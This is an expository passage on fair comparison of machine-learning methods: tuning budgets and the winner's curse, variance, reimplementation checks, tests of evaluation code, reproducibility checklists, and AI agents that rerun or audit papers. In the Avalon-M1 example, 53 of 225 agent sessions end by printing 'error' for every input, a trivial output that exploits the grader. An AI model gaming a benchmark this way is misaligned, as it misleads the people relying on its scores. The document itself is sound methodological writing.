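Fregonara and colleagues gave every model the same number of tries. If all the competitors tune on the test set but some search more than others, the inflation no longer cancels out. Zhang and colleagues simulated two systems that answer 500 questions, where every version of either system has the same true accuracy of about 60%. Each system reports the score of its best version on the questions used to choose it:

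| Versions tried by A | Versions tried by B | Average overstatement of A's accuracy | How often A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 points | 48% |
| 10 | 3 | 3.1 points | 76% |
| 50 | 3 | 4.0 points | 94% |

The last figure matches A's share of the versions, 50 out of 53.

Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. It can also make a tuned system look better than its default version, because selection cannot inflate the default's single score. Zhang and colleagues examined this with 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. They searched for better prompts using two methods, each with four budgets, which gave 176 comparisons between a tuned model and its default.

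They also developed a correction called SIREN, which starts after the search with a fixed shortlist of 6 or 10 prompts and a set of questions that the search did not use. SIREN randomly splits these questions in half. It uses the scores on one half to set each prompt's weight, then measures the accuracy of the weighted mix on the other half. It repeats this ten times and averages the results. To estimate the margin of error, it randomly varies how much each question counts.

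In one comparison, Yi-1.5 answered 19.6% of the mathematics questions correctly with its default prompt and 21.4% with the best prompt on the shortlist, so tuning seemed to help. SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, which suggests that it did not. In 167 of the 176 comparisons, SIREN matched the reference result on whether tuning had helped. The highest score on the shortlist matched it in only 109.

These figures exaggerate the winner's curse because the reference is the accuracy of SIREN's own weighted mix of prompts. The weighting used here gives a prompt only about 1.1 times the weight of one that is 10 points less accurate, so the reference is close to the average accuracy of the shortlist. A developer would normally use the best prompt instead. For Yi-1.5, the reversal means that a typical prompt on the shortlist was slightly worse than the default, though the best one may still have been better.

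Zhang and colleagues later compared each method with the expected result of its own selection rule. In that comparison, the highest score and SIREN were equally reliable. Both correctly indicated whether tuning had helped in 165 of the 176 cases, with average errors of 0.22 and 0.24 points. Most of the earlier disagreement therefore came from the difference between using the best prompt and using a mix. But this check treats the 1,101 law questions and 1,251 mathematics questions as if no others existed. It cannot detect a prompt that scored well on them by chance, so it probably understates the winner's curse.

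To measure the best prompt's accuracy, a developer can choose the prompt on half of the questions and score it on the other half. This removes the effect of lucky selection but makes the score noisier. In the same check, splitting the questions this way gave the right answer in 126 of the 176 cases, although the check favors methods that use every question.

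## Practices proposed for fair comparisons

If researchers try 50 versions of one method and only three of an equally good one, the first will usually score higher, so readers need to know how much each was tuned. Researchers have proposed ways to report tuning and to deal with noise, faulty reimplementations and scoring errors. Some take a few minutes, while others multiply the resources an experiment needs.

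### Scores for every tuning budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the score a method can be expected to reach at each tuning budget, not just its highest score. A team that has tried 50 random settings can calculate this from the 50 validation scores it already has, without extra training.

As in the earlier proof about the best of several scores, if a share F(v) of the recorded scores is at most v, the chance that the best of n trials is at most v is F(v)^n. Subtracting the same expression for the next lower score gives the chance that the best score is exactly v. The expected best is then the sum of all the scores, each multiplied by its chance:

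expected best of n = sum of v × (F(v)^n − F(next lower score)^n)

For the lowest score, the subtracted term is zero.

Suppose a team tries five settings for each of two methods. Method A scores 74, 75, 76, 77 and 78, and method B scores 60, 65, 70, 78 and 82. With two trials, the chance that B's best score is 78 is (4/5)² − (3/5)², or 0.28. Repeating this for every score and budget gives the middle columns below:

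| Trials allowed | A | B | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 76.8 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 76.7 |
| 3 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 79.6 |
| 5 | 77.6 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 82.0 |

A is the better choice for someone who can run only one or two trials, but B is better from three upward. Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in judging the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, beat a convolutional network with fewer than 10 trials but lost to it with more.

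The corrected columns address a flaw that Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) identified in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. The original formula allows the same trial to be drawn more than once from the five recorded scores. Because a repeated trial cannot improve the best score, the results are too low on average. The corrected formula averages the best score over every possible set of n different trials.

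In a simulation based on real document-classification results, with 25 recorded trials per method, the flaw in the original formula put the weaker of two networks ahead for budgets of 20 to 25 trials. The corrected formula can still depend on a single trial. With five recorded trials and a budget of five, for example, it returns the highest score. A team should therefore run many more trials than the largest budget it reports.

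A budget curve reveals unequal tuning only within the range of settings the team searched. If that range excludes a baseline's good settings, the baseline's whole curve is too low. The formula also assumes that trials are independent, as the earlier example of 20 tries did.

### The probability that A beats B

Even after equal tuning, a remaining gap between methods may be noise. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several sources of noise on five tasks, including image classification and predicting how protein fragments bind. The choice of data caused the most variance. A network's random starting values generally caused less than half as much, about the same as repeating the hyperparameter search. A study that changes only the random seed therefore leaves out the largest source of variance.

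Ideally, every run would have a new data split, a new seed and its own hyperparameter search. A hundred such runs took 1,070 hours. Running one search and using its settings in all 100 runs, while still varying everything else, took 21 hours. The drawback is that all the runs then share the luck of that one search. If each run's score has variance σ² and any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the average of k runs has a variance of

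(σ² ÷ k) × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, 100 runs are only about as informative as nine independent runs. Varying more things at once lowers the correlation. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the starting values, 100 runs were never more informative than about two ideal runs. When they varied everything except the settings, 100 runs were as informative as between 2 and 100 ideal runs, depending on the task.

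To compare two methods, they pair runs that use the same data split and count how often A scores higher. They conclude that A is better if the confidence interval for this share lies entirely above 50% and extends above 75%. For example, if A wins 36 of 50 pairs, its share is 72% and the interval is roughly 60 to 84%, so A passes. In simulations, the error rates of three rules were approximately:

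| Rule for declaring A better | Wrongly finds a difference | Misses a meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| A leads by a typical published margin in one run each | 10% | 75% |
| A leads by that margin on average over 50 runs | under 5% | 90% |
| A beats B often enough over 50 pairs | 5% | 30% |

The rule based on averages does badly because it requires such a large margin, about two standard deviations. A t-test would also avoid this problem, because it adjusts the margin to the noise and the number of runs. Most of the benefit of counting wins therefore comes from accounting for the noise, which other methods can also do.

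Like the significance tests on MovieLens 10M, this practice would not reveal a poorly set-up baseline. It would not reveal a bug either, and it applies to one dataset at a time, unlike the Friedman and sign tests used in forecasting.

### Comparing a copy with the original

A programmer can check a rewritten version of a published model by loading the same weights into it and the original, then comparing their outputs on the same inputs. *Towards Migrating Neural Network Implementations* (2025) reports such a test for networks translated between two software libraries. The largest difference was about 0.00000006, the size of a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic.

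Comparing benchmark scores is a weaker check on a reimplementation than comparing its individual outputs with the original's. *An Experience Report on Machine Learning Reproducibility* (2021) gives the example of a program that draws boxes around objects in photographs. If the original draws every box 5% too far to the left and the copy draws every box 5% too far to the right, they get the same score but disagree on every image.

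Comparing outputs can miss errors in training code, which caused most of the damage from bugs in GRU4REC-pytorch. A programmer can find these errors by running one training step in both programs, with the same starting weights and the same batch, and comparing the updated weights. Random operations such as dropout have to be switched off or made identical first.

These tests take little effort, but the original must still run. *T2J-BENCH* (2026) warns against using another rewritten version as the reference, because the test would then compare the quirks of two copies. With large models, small rounding differences can accumulate until correct copies give visibly different outputs. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) therefore uses formal rules to compare the programs' operations instead of their outputs.

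A perfect copy also reproduces the original's mistakes, so this test would not have helped with DROP.

### Answers with known scores

Developers can test evaluation code on answers whose scores they know in advance, such as a perfect answer, which should get full marks, and an empty one, which should get none. *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on microscope images, passed both checks on every task that has a file of correct answers. In *Anchor* (2026), a benchmark of 300 office tasks, the reference solution got full marks on every task and doing nothing earned no marks on any.

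An agent that does nothing passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), because those tasks require no change to the database and no particular reply.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) recommends setting the zero point at the score of the best trivial answer, such as a constant output, and testing automatically that trivial answers score about zero. In one of its programming tasks, agents had to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Printing "error" for every input scored 75% as much as the best honest solution, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

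It also helps to test a benchmark with a nearly correct answer. *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of office tasks for agents in India, includes a scripted agent that reads everything but makes two mistakes. This agent scored 80% on the public tax tasks, so those tasks would barely separate careful agents from careless ones.

The test answers have to suit the suspected fault. Giving every candidate the same score would have exposed the tie error in knowledge-graph completion, because the result should be no better than guessing. Counting the windows scored would have exposed the discarded batch in forecasting, as would testing a forecast that is wrong only in the last window. Perfect forecasts would not have exposed it, because their error is zero however many windows the program keeps.

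Tests with known answers can also miss a bug if they don't trigger it. DROP's evaluation code cut off decimals while the model was still writing, so feeding "12.25" to the scoring step would not have exposed the problem. A scripted agent would have revealed HAL's missing grades only if it ended its conversations the way the Generalist agent did, so Liu's proposal to publish the share of graded episodes is a useful addition.

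### Shared evaluation code and saved outputs

Evaluating every model with the same program removes accidental differences in prompts and scoring, such as those behind LLaMA-65B's 15-point range on MMLU. If programs differ, each result should at least be labeled with the one that produced it. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a common format that records the program, prompt template and generation settings for each score. It keeps both of LLaMA-65B's conflicting MMLU results, labeled by program, and warns when a new entry omits the program.

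A bug in shared code can affect every project that uses it, as happened with Informer's test code. A single repair can fix them all only if the projects load a central version. Many forecasting researchers had copied the code instead, so each repository needed its own fix.

Pinning the scoring code to one version prevents scores from changing without notice, but it also preserves known bugs until the maintainers release a new version and rescore the old results. An easy safeguard is to score the same outputs with a second program written by someone else. If the scores differ, either one program has a bug or the two use different definitions of the score.

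Rescoring is much easier when researchers publish each model's answer to every test example. Liu could regrade HAL's airline episodes without running any agents because HAL had saved the agents' actions. *Can Event Detectors Leave the Broadcast Camera?* (2026), a benchmark for tennis videos, comes with every method's predictions and a scoring program that needs only standard Python. The program reproduced every pooled result in the paper's main tables to the last digit, although the developers do not redistribute the videos.

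Released prediction files can also serve purposes their creators did not plan. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov, 2026) calculated the accuracies of separately trained language models from predictions that another team released in 2022.

Saving model outputs takes some storage and can expose secret test questions. Saved outputs don't show whether a baseline was tuned properly. They also lack any text the model would have written if the evaluation program hadn't stopped it too early, as Hugging Face found with decimal answers in DROP.

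### Letting each method's developers tune it

In a competition, each method is run by someone who understands its settings and wants it to win. This protects against the weak baselines that appear when one team runs every method. For example, competition among teams in the Netflix Prize kept lowering the error of matrix factorization.

Developers who enter their own methods in a benchmark competition do not all have the same time and computing power, and an older method may have nobody to enter it. If entrants can see the test data, they can also tune on it. AlgoPerf's organizers limit these problems by running every submission themselves with a fixed number of configurations, so they do much of the computing that competitors would otherwise do.

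### Whether checklists changed practice

Conferences have mostly relied on less strict measures. In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist on which researchers state whether they have described details such as their settings and computing resources. Several other conferences followed. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) notes that reviewers at NeurIPS and the vision conference ECCV assess the checklists, but neither conference requires researchers to release their code.

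Documentation has improved. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024.

The checklists do not seem to have caused this. Coakley and colleagues compared the yearly rate of improvement in reporting seven kinds of information before and after each conference introduced its checklist or guideline. The rate increased in only 15 of 35 cases, about what chance would produce. The clearest exception was the description of hardware at NeurIPS, where the yearly increase went from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points.

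This is fairly weak evidence that checklists have no effect. Some practices had little room to improve, since 91% of papers used open data by 2024. Without checklists, progress might also have slowed sooner.

Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They applied success rates from an earlier study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), instead of rerunning any papers themselves. That study reproduced 6 of 7 papers with code and data and 5 of 15 with data only. Because the first group had only seven papers, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 97%.

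Checklist answers are also hard to trust on their own. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analyzed 10,405 checklist responses from language-processing conferences. Authors claimed to release code for 46% of submissions. Reviewers rated those submissions as more reproducible, but their ratings don't show that the results can be reproduced. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that someone who invented their results could still tick every box.

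Reviews that run the code have had more direct effects. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how an AI agent checked 133 tables and figures in 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X conference, which would not publish papers with unresolved problems. Human reviewers approved 20 of the issues the agent raised, including missing code and differences between the code and the paper. The researchers whose papers were checked fixed or explained these issues, and the reviewers closed all 20, although some results were never fully reproduced.

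Whether the code ran did not reliably show whether anything was wrong. Of the 85 failed checks, 68 required no action from the researchers, for example because a full run would have taken too long, while three of the 48 successful checks did require action. Even a fully successful check confirms only that the code produces the published number, not that the baselines were tuned fairly.

Independent reproduction is also gaining some status. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), held yearly since 2018, is an official NeurIPS track this year and has accepted 16 papers.

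### AI agents that rerun papers

Agents could make such checks much cheaper, but they often fail to reproduce results. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents one attempt each at the main result of 100 NeurIPS papers from 2025. The best agent's success rate depended on what the original researchers had released:

| Released material | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
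|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so lack of computing power was not the main obstacle. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The study did not include the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these rates probably understate what agents can do. On CORE-Bench, an easier test in which agents rerun code that is known to work, recent models get nearly everything right.

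With success rates like these, an agent's failure to reproduce a paper is weak evidence against the paper. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes a much larger project that had the same difficulty. More than 1,200 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from the ICML conference. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266 (12%). They reported at least one claim as false or contested in 23% of the papers, and different teams reached conflicting results on 242.

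Some of the reported errors were real. In one case, padding, the filler that programs add to make inputs equally long, had distorted an evaluation. Other reports resulted from the agents' own mistakes. According to Dong and colleagues, the organizers withdrew one accusation after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

### AI agents that look for bugs

Agents can also read the code and compare it with the paper, which takes fewer resources than repeating the experiments. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 papers this way in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Their system reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with available code. Eleven researchers examined 120 of the discrepancies and judged only 2 incorrect and 10 trivial.

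This low error rate means that the reports are worth reading, but it does not measure how many problems the system missed. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested 22 models on 92 known discrepancies between papers and their code, and the best model found 46.7% of them. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that there are no problems.

Results vary widely because studies count success differently. *ReproRepo* (2026) reports that agents identified at least one problem that users had already reported for about 90% of papers, at roughly $1.30 per paper. Finding one problem is much easier than finding them all. By contrast, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2025 study of serious errors in manuscripts in which no model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of a model's reports matched a known error.

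A reported error that isn't on the list of known errors may still be real, since the list may be incomplete. Agents seem to notice different things from people. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), agents found statistical code that ran normally but calculated the wrong quantity, an error that human reviewers had missed. Many of the bugs in earlier sections were of this kind. Unequal tuning is harder to find by reading the released code, which often contains the chosen settings but not the search that led to them.

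### When full tuning is unaffordable

The main objection to careful comparisons is that they take too much compute. If each of 100 runs has its own 200-trial search, a team must train each method 20,000 times. If all the runs share one search, the total falls to 300, but a company that spends months training one large language model cannot train it even 300 times.

Many of these practices need no extra training, so high training costs don't excuse scoring errors or failure to report the size of the hyperparameter search. Testing evaluation code with an empty answer is as easy for a large model as for a small one, and saving a model's outputs costs almost nothing compared with training it. A budget curve uses scores the team already has.

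Developers can tune settings on small models and transfer them to larger ones, but the dispute over Muon shows that results can depend heavily on the transfer rule. A team can test the rule by trying a few neighboring settings at the largest model size its compute budget allows, for both the baseline and the new method.

Researchers who have trained only one model per method can also limit their claim to those models. They can use the test questions to estimate whether one would beat the other on similar questions, which is enough for a customer choosing between the two. A researcher choosing a training method needs to know whether the winning method would win again with another seed or another set of data, and this estimate does not show that.

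A comparison can be fair without exhaustive tuning if every method gets the same small tuning budget and the paper reports it, but the result applies only to that budget. In the experiment by Dodge and colleagues, logistic regression would have beaten the convolutional network with five trials each, and someone who relied on that result but could run 50 trials would have chosen the wrong method.
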